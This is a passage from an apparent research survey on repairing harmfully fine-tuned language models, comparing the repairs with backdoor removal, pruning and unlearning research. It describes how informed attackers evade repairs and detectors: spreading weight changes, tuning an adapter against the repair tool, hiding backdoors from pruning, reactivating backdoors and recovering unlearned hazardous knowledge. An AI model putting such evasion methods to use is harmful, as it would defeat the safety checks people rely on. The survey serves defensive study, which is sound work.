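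The spread fine-tunes evaded the repair while changing the weights less than 40% as much in total as the ordinary fine-tunes did.

Attackers who knew the repair did not always defeat it, though. Another attack was designed to make the model harmful without relying on the components that the repair would remove. One of its three runs failed to remove enough refusals to count as a success. In the other two, the repair brought refusals back to 72% and 94%.

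Other repairs also worked on the spread fine-tunes. At its strictest setting, a projection similar to the one in Safe LoRA restored refusals to between 94% and 98%. Shrinking each table's change to the same size, without altering its direction, did equally well. It worked less well on ordinary fine-tunes, where refusals recovered to between 28% and 78%, so the attacker had evaded one repair but become easier to stop with a cruder one. However, the shrinking left only 8% of the spread change, so it would probably also have erased most of what the model had learned for a customer's task.

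These fine-tunes were trained only on harmful data, so they had no such task and a provider could have discarded them. The experiments therefore don't show that an attacker can spread the harm this way and still deliver an adapter worth keeping. The informed attacks were also tested only on Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts.

### A publisher who holds the repair tool

NeWTral contains two translators, networks that each turn an adapter's weights into new ones. The cautious translator makes small corrections and preserves most of the adapter's expertise, while the aggressive one makes large corrections and loses much more of it. A third, smaller network sets the blend of the two for each matrix. NeWTral corrects each of the adapter's thin matrices separately, and the model then uses the products of the corrected matrices.

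The tool offers some protection against people who adapt their prompts. Arazzi and colleagues tested it with an automated system that keeps rewriting a harmful request when the model refuses. The system succeeded on 71.8% of requests before the repair and 27.9% after it. A publisher is in a stronger position than someone writing prompts, because the publisher sets the model's weights before the repair.

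A publisher who also has a copy of NeWTral can adjust an adapter until the tool's output is harmful again. Arazzi and colleagues tried this on 18 pairs of thin matrices from six adapters and cancelled 48.9% of the correction. They then attacked all 196 pairs in one adapter and repaired it as a model hub would.

| Adapter | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original, before repair | 82.5% |
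| Original, after repair | 2.5% |
| Attacked, after repair | 85.0% |

The attack undid all of the repair's effect on behaviour, and Arazzi and colleagues conclude that cancelling less than half of the correction (48.9%) was enough to do this. They may be right, but the two results come from different tests. The 48.9% describes 18 pairs that they call "responsive", and they give no corresponding figure for the adapter that answered 85.0% of the questions.

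The behavioural result comes from one adapter. All three percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been as few as 40 questions, although the gap between 2.5% and 85.0% is far too large to be chance. Arazzi and colleagues report no knowledge score for the attacked adapter, so it might have lost some of the expertise that would make people download it. The experiment shows that an informed publisher can defeat NeWTral, but it gives little evidence of how reliably the attack works or what trade-offs it involves.

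### Whether evasion leaves a mark in the weights

A defender who can't repair an evasive fine-tune might still be able to recognise and reject it. *Refusal Localizes* built a detector that measures how evenly a weight change is spread over its 16 components:

$$E = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{16\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

The score is 1 if all the components are equally strong and 1/16 if there is only one. It was at most 0.554 for 75 harmless fine-tunes and about 0.973 for the spread attack. A defender can compute the score from the adapter alone, but needs a set of harmless adapters to compare it against. The harmless fine-tunes all used parts of the Alpaca dataset, so harmless adapters trained on other data might score higher.

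The paper also tested whether the attacker could avoid detection by spreading the change less evenly. The repair failed across a roughly 300-fold range of the setting that controls the spread, and the score fell only to about 0.80, still far above the harmless range. By then the total weight change had more than doubled. An attacker who can adjust only this setting would be caught, but the paper did not test one who trains directly against the detector.

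A harmful fine-tune may at least partly survive the repair and escape detection without any attempt at evasion. Of 26 successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, 14 kept the repair from restoring 80% of the original refusals. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 3 of the 75 harmless fine-tunes, the detector caught only the three spread attacks among those 14. Ten of the eleven it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes, with scores well inside the harmless range.

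For the attack on NeWTral, Arazzi and colleagues compared the publisher's changes to the adapter with the correction NeWTral would have applied to the original. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of −0.78 over 28 pairs of matrices and none above −0.64. For adapters retrained with safety data, the average was +0.53, and none of 3,136 pairs fell below +0.18.

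The separation is clear, but a recipient would have trouble using it. Measuring the publisher's changes requires the adapter as it was before the attack, and the publisher has no reason to release that. The comparison also leaves out ordinary updates made without safety data. Their cosine might well be near zero, which would make the gap narrower than the one between −0.64 and +0.18.

The mark might not survive an attempt to hide it either. Suppose a toy repair adds the same correction $c$ to every adapter. A publisher who wants the harmful adapter $W$ to come out must submit $W - c$. The change from $W$ is then exactly $-c$, which gives a cosine of −1. But the publisher doesn't need to get $W$ back, since another harmful adapter would do. If that adapter differs from $W$ by some change $m$ at right angles to $c$, the cosine becomes

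$$-\frac{\lVert c\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2 + \lVert m\rVert^2}}$$

If $m$ is three times as large as $c$, this is −0.32. The mark gets fainter but never disappears. The total change also becomes more than three times as large, which a defender might notice in other ways. Arazzi and colleagues did not test a publisher who tries to hide the mark.

The detection of backdoored adapters, which misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, is a discouraging precedent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes PEFTGuard, a classifier that recognises such adapters from their weights. It was almost perfect on a benchmark of 13,300 adapters. A later attack placed the backdoor mainly in the parts of the adapter that mattered least for its task, and PEFTGuard detected none of the resulting adapters.

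### How much carries over to resets

Removing the two strongest components is similar to resetting the highest-scoring weights, because both undo the top of a ranking and leave the rest. The spread attack shows that an attacker can flatten such a ranking in a real model, as the case for evasion predicts. However, a change that is even across components need not be even across individual weights. The difference is easy to see in a toy table of 100 by 100 weights, where the percentages are shares of the squared size of the harmful change:

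| Harmful change | Undone by removing two components | Undone by resetting 400 changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Equal changes to 20 weights on the diagonal (20 equal components) | 10% | 100% |
| One component, spread equally over all 10,000 weights | 100% | 4% |
| 20 equal components, spread equally over all 10,000 weights | 10% | 4% |

*Refusal Localizes* does not report how evenly the spread attack changed individual weights, so the resulting fine-tunes could resemble either the first row or the third. An attacker who wanted to evade both kinds of repair would need a fine-tune like the one in the third row.

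The attacker also has less control over the ranking in Yang and colleagues' rule than over a ranking by component strength, which is a property of the attacker's own weight change. Their rule ranks weights by their effect on the harmful direction and ranks them again in every round, so an attacker would have to keep the harm out of the selected weights every time. The NeWTral result suggests that complexity alone doesn't make a repair safe, since a publisher can run the repair privately and adjust the adapter in response. But NeWTral's output changes smoothly with its input, which makes it easy to work out which adjustments help. A weight is either reset or not, so finding the right adjustments against a reset would probably take more effort.

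The freezing experiments suggest a more specific weakness in Yang and colleagues' repair, which never examines the last third of the network. Harmful fine-tuning of only the last four layers of Llama 3.1 8B reduced refusals to at most 1% and produced a harmful rate of 70% to 75%. Such a fine-tune would leave the harmful direction exactly as it was in the original model, so the repair would find no difference to correct. This follows from how the repair's rule works, but no published experiment has tested it.

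A defender could close this gap quite easily. By comparing the fine-tuned weights with the originals, the defender would see that only the last layers had changed, and could then reset those layers or measure the direction later in the network. Yang and colleagues saw little benefit from measuring the direction at a later layer, but they did not test fine-tunes that changed only the last layers. A provider could also create the problem by accident if it froze the early layers during training and then relied on this repair, because freezing pushes the harm towards the layers that the repair does not cover.

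An attacker with the original model could probably predict much of Antidote's ranking of weights before training starts, because the scores depend on the size of each weight and its input, and fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that such predictions can be accurate enough for an attack in the reverse case, where the harm appears only after a user prunes the model to make it smaller. Pruning for compression removes weights from the opposite end of the ranking from Antidote, but in both cases the attacker has to predict which weights will be removed.

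An attacker who predicted which weights Antidote would delete might still fail to evade it, because the deletions may disrupt harmful answers anyway. Zhang and colleagues measured low rates of harmful answers after Antidote, and these hardly changed as the share of harmful training data rose from zero to 20%. However, none of those fine-tunes was designed with Antidote in mind.

### What an attacker can do with data alone

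The informed attacks on the two repairs assume much more control than a customer of a fine-tuning service has.

| Defence | What the attacker controlled | Could a customer who supplies only data do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer freezing | The training examples | Yes, if the examples pass screening |
| Removing two components | How training spreads the weight change | Not by changing the harmful share of the data, and other ways are untested |
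| NeWTral | Every weight in the adapter, plus a copy of the repair | Not directly, because the provider's training sets the weights |

For the component repair, *Refusal Localizes* provides some evidence about the effect of training data. It trained 15 adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, using data that ranged from zero to 100% harmful. The evenness score stayed between about 0.21 and 0.25, far below the spread attack's 0.97, so changing the share of harmful data gave the customer almost no influence over how the change was spread. Carefully choosing the content of the examples might give a customer more influence, but the paper did not test that.

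The training data did affect how many components had to be removed. When 5% of the examples were harmful, removing one component was enough in two of three runs. When 35% were harmful, one of three runs required removing four, so a provider that always removed two would have failed to repair it. The defender could not tell how many to remove from either the evenness score or the share of the change in the top two components. Removing four restored refusals to at least 98% in all nine runs that mixed harmful and harmless data.

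It was hard to judge how much the repair hurt task performance. With the smallest sufficient repair, the models kept on average 98% of their improvement in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in word overlap between their own answers and the references. A customer who cared about the written answers might find the loss in word overlap unacceptable.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *Gradient Immunity* that an attacker who controls the whole training pipeline can trivially circumvent defences applied during or after fine-tuning. This is true of a private copy, because its owner can skip the repair. But an attacker who publishes the model on a hub has to defeat the recipient's repair in advance, as in the NeWTral experiment.

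The most important case for fine-tuning services, in which a customer knows the selection rule and designs the training data around it, remains untested. The customer might be able to choose examples that push the harm into weights the rule doesn't select, or the provider's training procedure might leave them too little control to do so.

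## Lessons from attacks on backdoor removal and pruning

Nobody has published an attack on the resets themselves, but researchers have been attacking a similar repair, backdoor removal, since 2018. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. In one early example, a face recognition network identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker chose, but otherwise identifies people correctly. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding examples that contain the trigger and have false labels to the training data, or by training the network themselves before handing it over.

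Many backdoor defences use pruning, which means they score a network's neurons and delete the most suspicious ones. Each neuron combines many weights into one output, so deleting it removes all of those weights. Like resets, pruning has a limited budget because the network must stay accurate on ordinary inputs. The backdoor success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's result, corresponds to the harmful rate.

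### Deleting dormant neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that backdoors tend to use neurons that are dormant on ordinary inputs. The method runs the network on clean inputs and records the average output of each neuron in one late layer. It then deletes neurons in order, starting with the lowest average output, and stops when accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by more than 4%.

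Pruning lowered the backdoor success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recognition network, from 77% to 13% in a spoken digit network and from 98% to 35% in a traffic sign network. These drops came only after 68% to 82% of the pruned layer's neurons were removed, but accuracy hardly changed because those neurons did little on ordinary inputs.

Liu and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows the pruning rule and controls the training but lacks the defender's test data. This attacker made the backdoor depend on the same neurons as ordinary recognition, so that the dormant neurons served as decoys. In the face network, the backdoor kept working until pruning pushed accuracy below 23%. In the digit network, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

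This result weakens one argument against evasion, that an attacker would struggle to make the harm and the task depend on the same weights. The attacker came close to doing this, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The backdoor also didn't have to be spread widely. All the activity, clean and triggered, took place in 3% of the layer's neurons in the traffic sign network and 15% in the digit network. A harmful change can therefore survive by sharing weights with the task as well as by covering many weights.

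In response, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned network on clean data. The table gives the backdoor success rate for each combination of attack and repair.

| Network | Attacker | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Knows the pruning rule | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
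| Digits | Knows the pruning rule | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Knows the pruning rule | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Pruning and fine-tuning each change neurons that the other leaves mostly intact. Pruning deletes dormant neurons, which fine-tuning on clean data barely changes because they have almost no effect on the loss. If the attacker moves the backdoor into active neurons, pruning misses it, but fine-tuning changes those neurons. Combining the two steps never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

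The attacker in these tests had prepared for pruning but not for the fine-tuning that followed it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a backdoor that would survive both steps. Later attacks survived both, including some that were not designed specifically to resist pruning. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) still hides backdoors for AI agents in dormant neurons. It notes that this makes the neurons candidates for pruning but does not establish whether pruning would remove the backdoor.

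### Scoring neurons by sensitivity

Later defences replaced dormancy with scores closer to the gradient-based saliency that safety restoration uses. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, noticed that backdoored networks are unusually fragile. They scaled each neuron's weights $w$ and bias $b$ (a constant added to its output) up or down by a small proportion, choosing the changes that do the most damage on clean images:

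$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the changes, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's values by that neuron's own factor. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones under changes of the same size. In most of these errors, the network predicted the attacker's chosen label, although none of the images contained the trigger. The neurons most sensitive to such changes therefore seemed likely to belong to the backdoor.

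The repair, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives every neuron a mask between 0 and 1. It adjusts the masks so that the network stays accurate both with and without the damaging changes, then deletes neurons whose mask is below 0.2. The image classifier in the main tests had about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to fit the masks. ANP lowered the average success rate of six backdoors from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning left the average success rate at 21.3% on the same networks. In one case ANP deleted 233 neurons, about 5% of the total.

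The six attacks all came from earlier papers, so nobody had designed them to evade ANP. Their low success rates, like the 125 fine-tuned models that Yang and colleagues repaired, show that ordinary attacks leave the unwanted behaviour in parts of the model that the rule selects.

### Spreading a backdoor through the network

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) asked whether a backdoor can avoid standing out in the weights in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. This is the closest published analogue to spreading a harmful fine-tune across the weights. They tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences. Many of these attacks hide the trigger from people or hide its effect on the network's internal representations, but each failed against at least one defence that prunes or retrains the network.

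To explain this, they measured how much the trigger changes each neuron's output:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(x') \rVert_2$$

In this formula, $f_k(x)$ is the output of neuron $k$ for a clean image $x$, and $x'$ is the same image with the trigger added. Only someone who knows the trigger can compute the score, so it is useful for analysis but not as a practical defence. Existing attacks produced a few neurons with very high scores. Deleting those neurons removed the backdoor and left accuracy high for all ten attacks that Xu and colleagues examined this way.

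The researchers then built an attack called Grond, in which the attacker controls training and keeps the backdoor from concentrating in a few prominent neurons. The table compares Grond's success rate on one image classifier with those of BadNets, an early attack, and Narcissus, the older attack that held up best on average.

| Repair | BadNets | Narcissus | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
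| Fine-Pruning | 71.7% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| ANP | 1.1% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| CLP, which deletes neurons that could amplify small input changes | 49.0% | 97.8% | 87.9% |
| RNP, which deletes neurons exposed by unlearning and relearning | 13.8% | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| FT-SAM, which retrains to reduce unusually large weights | 2.8% | 24.0% | 80.1% |

Grond's evasion caused no visible loss of accuracy. The network with the spread backdoor classified 93.4% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.1% for the one with BadNets. Xu and colleagues also tested the attack on a second network with and without the part that spreads the backdoor. FT-SAM cut the success rate to 2.4% without spreading, but the rate stayed at 92.0% with it.

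Stronger defenders did not do much better. Xu and colleagues tested a defender who knew the exact trigger and deleted the neurons it affected most. The network lost accuracy on clean images because those neurons could no longer be separated from the useful ones. Adding noise to the neurons lowered clean accuracy from about 94% to 84% without stopping the backdoor. Five methods for detecting backdoored networks flagged at most 5 of 20.

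These results support the case for evasion more directly than any of the research on refusals, because several different rules failed once the attacker flattened the ranking. However, Grond's trigger imitates features that the network already associates with the target label, so some of the backdoor's resilience may come from overlap with ordinary recognition rather than from spreading. Spreading also gave only small improvements against ANP when Xu and colleagues added it to three older attacks, so the attacker may need a behaviour that suits spreading.

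Some signals are harder to hide. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests CleanSight, a defence that monitors the model's attention over an image as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Attackers who knew the defence trained three backdoors to flatten the attention spikes that it uses to decide what to prune. These backdoors succeeded 89% to 100% of the time without CleanSight and never with it. According to the paper, such a backdoor has to direct attention to the trigger, so an attacker cannot fully hide the signal without breaking the backdoor. A saliency score would be equally hard to evade if it measured something that harmful answers require, but the experiments with frozen weights and layers have not found a small set of weights like that for refusals.

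### Backdoors that come back

A backdoor can survive a repair even when its success rate afterward is low. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly trained repaired image classifiers on data that included a few triggered images. The backdoors returned quickly, with an average success rate of about 82% after ANP and about 85% after FST, a repair based on fine-tuning. Clean networks given the same training did not pick up the backdoor, so the repaired ones must have kept part of it.

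One repair held up under further training. In this repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger and trains the network to label triggered images correctly. For one of their networks, the attack success rate was 1.3% after the repair and only 2.2% after the further training.

To find out why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, and the repaired one, $W_1$:

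$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

With most repairs, the backdoor's success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of its mixture with the repaired one. After exact purification, the rate stayed low until that share passed 80%. Ordinary repairs had apparently stopped as soon as the backdoor stopped working, which left the network close to the backdoored version.

Their defence, Path-Aware Minimization, does not need the real trigger. It trains on reconstructed triggers and computes each update at a point part of the way back towards the backdoored network, which moves the repaired network further from the backdoored one. After the same brief retraining, the attack success rate was 4.6% on the network described above and 7.5% in tests on a larger set of image classes. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found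 a similar pattern in newer models. Pruned models regained their backdoors after training on as few as 50 triggered examples, but backdoors returned much more slowly after a repair that removes whole directions from the weights.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model to reactivate a backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) slightly altered the trigger and left the repaired networks unchanged. Six repairs had reduced the backdoor's average success rate to 17.0%. The altered triggers raised it to 93.9% when the attacker could read the weights, and to 59.9% when the attacker could only query the network.

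Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors were dormant, but their control experiment suggests this is only part of the explanation. The same technique succeeded on clean networks of that type 85.0% of the time when the attacker could read the weights, and 57.0% of the time with queries alone. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool most image classifiers, with or without a backdoor. On a harder dataset, the gap between repaired and clean networks was wider, with success rates of 71.0% and 39.8%. Min and colleagues designed a similar query-based attack to have little effect on clean networks, and it still raised success rates on repaired ones by an average of 66 points. Newer repairs resist such attacks only partly. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that its repair kept the success rate of reactivated backdoors below 50% in half of the cases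 tested.

Resetting a few weights also leaves most of a harmful fine-tune in place, so later training on a customer's data could plausibly bring the harmful answers back. Although a clean image classifier doesn't learn a backdoor from a few examples, an aligned model that nobody has tampered with can stop refusing harmful requests after training on ten. A test would therefore have to show that the restored model loses its refusals more easily than the original aligned model before anyone could conclude that the repair was superficial.

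### Anticipating standard pruning rules

The research on image classifiers mostly concerns attackers who plan for a defence. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* describes an attacker who plans for pruning, an ordinary engineering step that makes a language model smaller. The harm appears only after a user prunes the model. The attacker knows the three pruning methods offered by vLLM, a popular program for running language models, but not which one the user will choose, how many weights the user will delete, or what text the user will use to score the weights.

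One of the three methods ranks weights by the Wanda score, as Antidote does. The table shows harmful rates when users deleted the half of the weights with the lowest Wanda scores.

| Model | Attacked, before pruning | Attacked, after pruning | Never attacked, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 16.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.0% | 80.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.3% | 93.0% | 22.0% |

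The attack was less reliable against SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights as it prunes. After SparseGPT pruned half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, the harmful rate was 36.0%.

The attack works because the rankings are easy to predict. In most cases, the user deleted more than 99% of the weights that the attacker most needed deleted, even though the two computed their scores on different text. A defender who relies on Wanda scores therefore gains little by keeping the scoring data secret. The accuracy of these predictions at the top of the ranking, where Antidote deletes weights, remains untested.

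Users have several partial defenses. With SparseGPT, scoring the weights on harmful requests paired with refusals cut the harmful rate from 86.7% to 3.7% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but lowered benchmark scores by a few points. With Wanda, the same change made almost no difference. Training the pruned model on refusals brought its harmful rate close to zero within five updates, but the user has to know what kind of harm to look for.

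Another defense is to keep a small share of the lowest-scoring weights, since the harm appears only when pruning deletes the weights that were suppressing it. This worked when the user chose those weights with scores from the model before the attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful rate after Wanda pruning fell from 92.3% to 1.3%. With scores from the published model, it fell only to 35.7% on Llama and stayed above 70% on OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. *Fewer Weights* treats the better version as hypothetical because it assumes users have only the published model. A recipient who also has the original model could probably compute scores close to the ones needed.

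The attack also shows that changing a model's weights can expose hidden harmful behavior. Someone who repairs a downloaded model by deleting weights should therefore test afterwards how often it gives harmful answers, even if it refused every harmful request before the repair.

### Where the comparison with refusals breaks down

#### A restorer can measure the harm

A backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, which the defender usually doesn't know. Liu and colleagues point out that their defender therefore cannot tell when they have pruned enough neurons. The loss of refusals, by contrast, is broad, and anyone with a list of harmful questions can measure it, so someone restoring safety can keep repairing the model until the rate of harmful answers falls.

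Being able to test for the harm will probably help a restorer more in retraining the model than in choosing which weights to reset. In the backdoor studies, defenders who knew the trigger could retrain a network so thoroughly that the backdoor hardly came back, but knowing the trigger did not help them prune the Grond backdoor without losing accuracy.

#### Backdoors add a behaviour, while refusals go missing

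A defender can hope to delete a backdoor because it is a behaviour the attacker added. A harmful fine-tune mostly suppresses behaviour the model already had, and deleting weights doesn't obviously restore it. This is a reason to expect resetting weights to their original values to work better than Antidote's approach of zeroing them.

The difference may also affect how easy a backdoor or a harmful fine-tune is to hide. A backdoor only has to respond to one trigger, while a harmful fine-tune has to change the model's answers to most harmful requests. This broader change in behavior might leave more evidence in the weights, but refusals are fragile enough that a small change can remove them, so either one could be harder to hide.

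#### A restorer often has the original weights

Most research on backdoor removal assumes that the defender has no clean copy of the model, but restorers often have the original aligned weights and can see what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, studied this case in language models with a few hundred million weights. The backdoor made a model agree with wrong answers suggested by the user. Khilar measured how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and compared the result with harmless fine-tunes of the same model. The top-ranked word or fragment was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

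Attackers who knew the method defeated it. When they left the examined layers out of the backdoor training and then disguised those layers with harmless-looking changes, the method failed to identify the trigger in any of the 16 backdoored models. Attackers who trained directly against the method's score also escaped detection for both trigger designs tested, and their backdoors still worked every time. Khilar had earlier tried three other rules for choosing which weights to examine, all based on the size of the weight changes, and found an easy way around each.

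Khilar also reset every examined weight in one of the backdoored models to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The weights that revealed the trigger were evidently not the ones the backdoor depended on, so a high score was a poor guide to which weights to reset.

This is the closest any of the backdoor studies comes to testing a reset, but the reset covered only some of the tables in every second layer near the start of the network. In other tests on a 32-layer model, no group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. A larger reset might therefore have worked, while damaging more of whatever else the fine-tune had taught the model.

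#### A harmful fine-tune can have a trigger too

Backdoor removal in language models has improved considerably. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that pruning rules for image classifiers transfer poorly to language models because a backdoor changes one label in a classifier but redirects a whole passage of text in a language model. Their rule changes 0.1% of the neurons. Across six open models, it reduced backdoor success by more than 95% from its starting level and preserved an average of 97% of normal performance.

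Li and colleagues used backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger word. Such a fine-tune makes testing much less useful to the restorer, because the model can refuse every ordinary harmful question. Its rate of harmful answers then looks normal, and nobody sees a reason to repair it.

The defender first has to find the trigger. The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) can suppress a language model's backdoor without a clean copy of the model and with little effect on its refusals, but only after someone has identified the trigger. Li and colleagues search for words that act like triggers. Their results suggest that finding one is easier than it sounds, because words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors they studied.

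## Lessons from attacks on unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training change a model before an attacker gets it, whereas backdoor removal and refusal restoration work on a model that an attacker may already have changed. Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, so that someone who gets past its refusals finds nothing useful. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune for harm. Researchers have attacked these two defences much more often than they have attacked restoration, and most of the defences they attacked failed.

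Developers usually unlearn with two sets of text. The forget set covers the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set covers what the model should keep. They adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the second is low when it still does well on the retain set. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, methods that change the model's weights depend on the assumption that its answers to test questions show how much of the knowledge is left. Most of the attacks below succeeded because that assumption was wrong.

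### The order of moves

A developer who releases an unlearned or tamper-resistant model can't change downloaded copies, so an attacker can try one attack after another and keep whichever version works. In safety restoration, the defender acts after the attacker, but loses most of that advantage by deciding on the repair in advance.

An inequality makes the difference precise. Let $H(A, R)$ be the harmful rate when the attacker makes fine-tune $A$ and the defender applies repair $R$. Then

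$$\max_A \min_R H(A,R) \;\le\; \min_R \max_A H(A,R)$$

Resetting weights can protect less when the attacker knows in advance which weights will be reset. Suppose a toy model has two halves, the attacker can put the harm in either one, and the defender can reset only one. A defender who examines the fine-tune first can reset the half with the harm, which brings the harmful rate to zero. But if the defender has already committed to resetting the first half, an attacker who knows this will put the harm in the second, and it will survive the reset.

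Automatic repair with a published rule and tamper-resistant training are both on the right-hand side of this inequality. The remaining difference is that an attacker facing a repair gets only one try that counts, but this matters little to a publisher who can test the attack privately first.

Attacks on unlearning also reverse the roles. The attacker tries to recover knowledge that the developer suppressed, just as a restorer tries to recover refusals that a harmful fine-tune suppressed. When unlearned knowledge returns easily, that is bad for unlearning but mildly encouraging for restoration.

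### Recovering unlearned knowledge

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning protects a model any better than ordinary refusal training. They measured hazardous knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. Zephyr 7B, an open model, answered 64.4% correctly before any protection, compared with 25% for guessing.

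They tested two unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's hidden states towards noise when the input is hazardous text. NPO lowers the probability of unwanted answers while limiting how far the model drifts from the original. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under each protection.

| Attempt to recover the knowledge | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
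| Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the hidden states | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Ten examples without hazardous content cannot have taught the model hundreds of answers about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU did worse than refusal training against all three attacks. NPO resisted them best, but it lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%. RMU's developers had claimed protection only against people who query the model, and most of these attacks need access to the weights.

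The last row is relevant to selection rules because a saliency score picked the weights to delete. They made up 0.9% of the model for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for refusal training, so much of the suppression depended on few weights. Someone restoring safety would hope the same is true of a harmful fine-tune. However, none of the three protections had been designed to avoid such concentration.

Fine-tuning always leaves some doubt about whether it revealed old knowledge or taught it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) addressed this with facts that nobody can infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They then compared its accuracy with the original model's after the same retraining.

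Under all three unlearning methods, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on knowledge from its original training. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one test, Deeb and Roger strengthened it until accuracy on material the model was meant to keep dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

Knowledge from a later fine-tune seemed harder to recover. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birthdays and then had it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the model got fewer than 35% of the held-out birthdays right. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, which suggests that little was left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. That would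 help restoration, since a harmful fine-tune is also a recent addition, but they tested only one dataset of this kind.

Another of their experiments is closer to a partial reset. They taught the model birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the information had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and ran the unlearning on the second. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. A repair that changes only some layers could likewise stop the harmful answers while leaving their source intact in the others. Measuring the rate of harmful answers right after the repair would not reveal this.

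### Unlearning undone by rounding

Many people who run open models store each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. With $N$ bits, a simple version rounds every weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a step

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 200, the quantization step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8, both values round to 0 at 4 bits and the change is lost. At 8 bits, they round to 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change remains.

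Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding a model's weights to lower precision can bring unlearned knowledge back. Models trained with unlearning methods that try to preserve usefulness kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Unlearning the Harry Potter novels lowered one model's score for reproducing their text from 99.8 to 13.0. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6, not far below the original model's 85.3 after the same rounding. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

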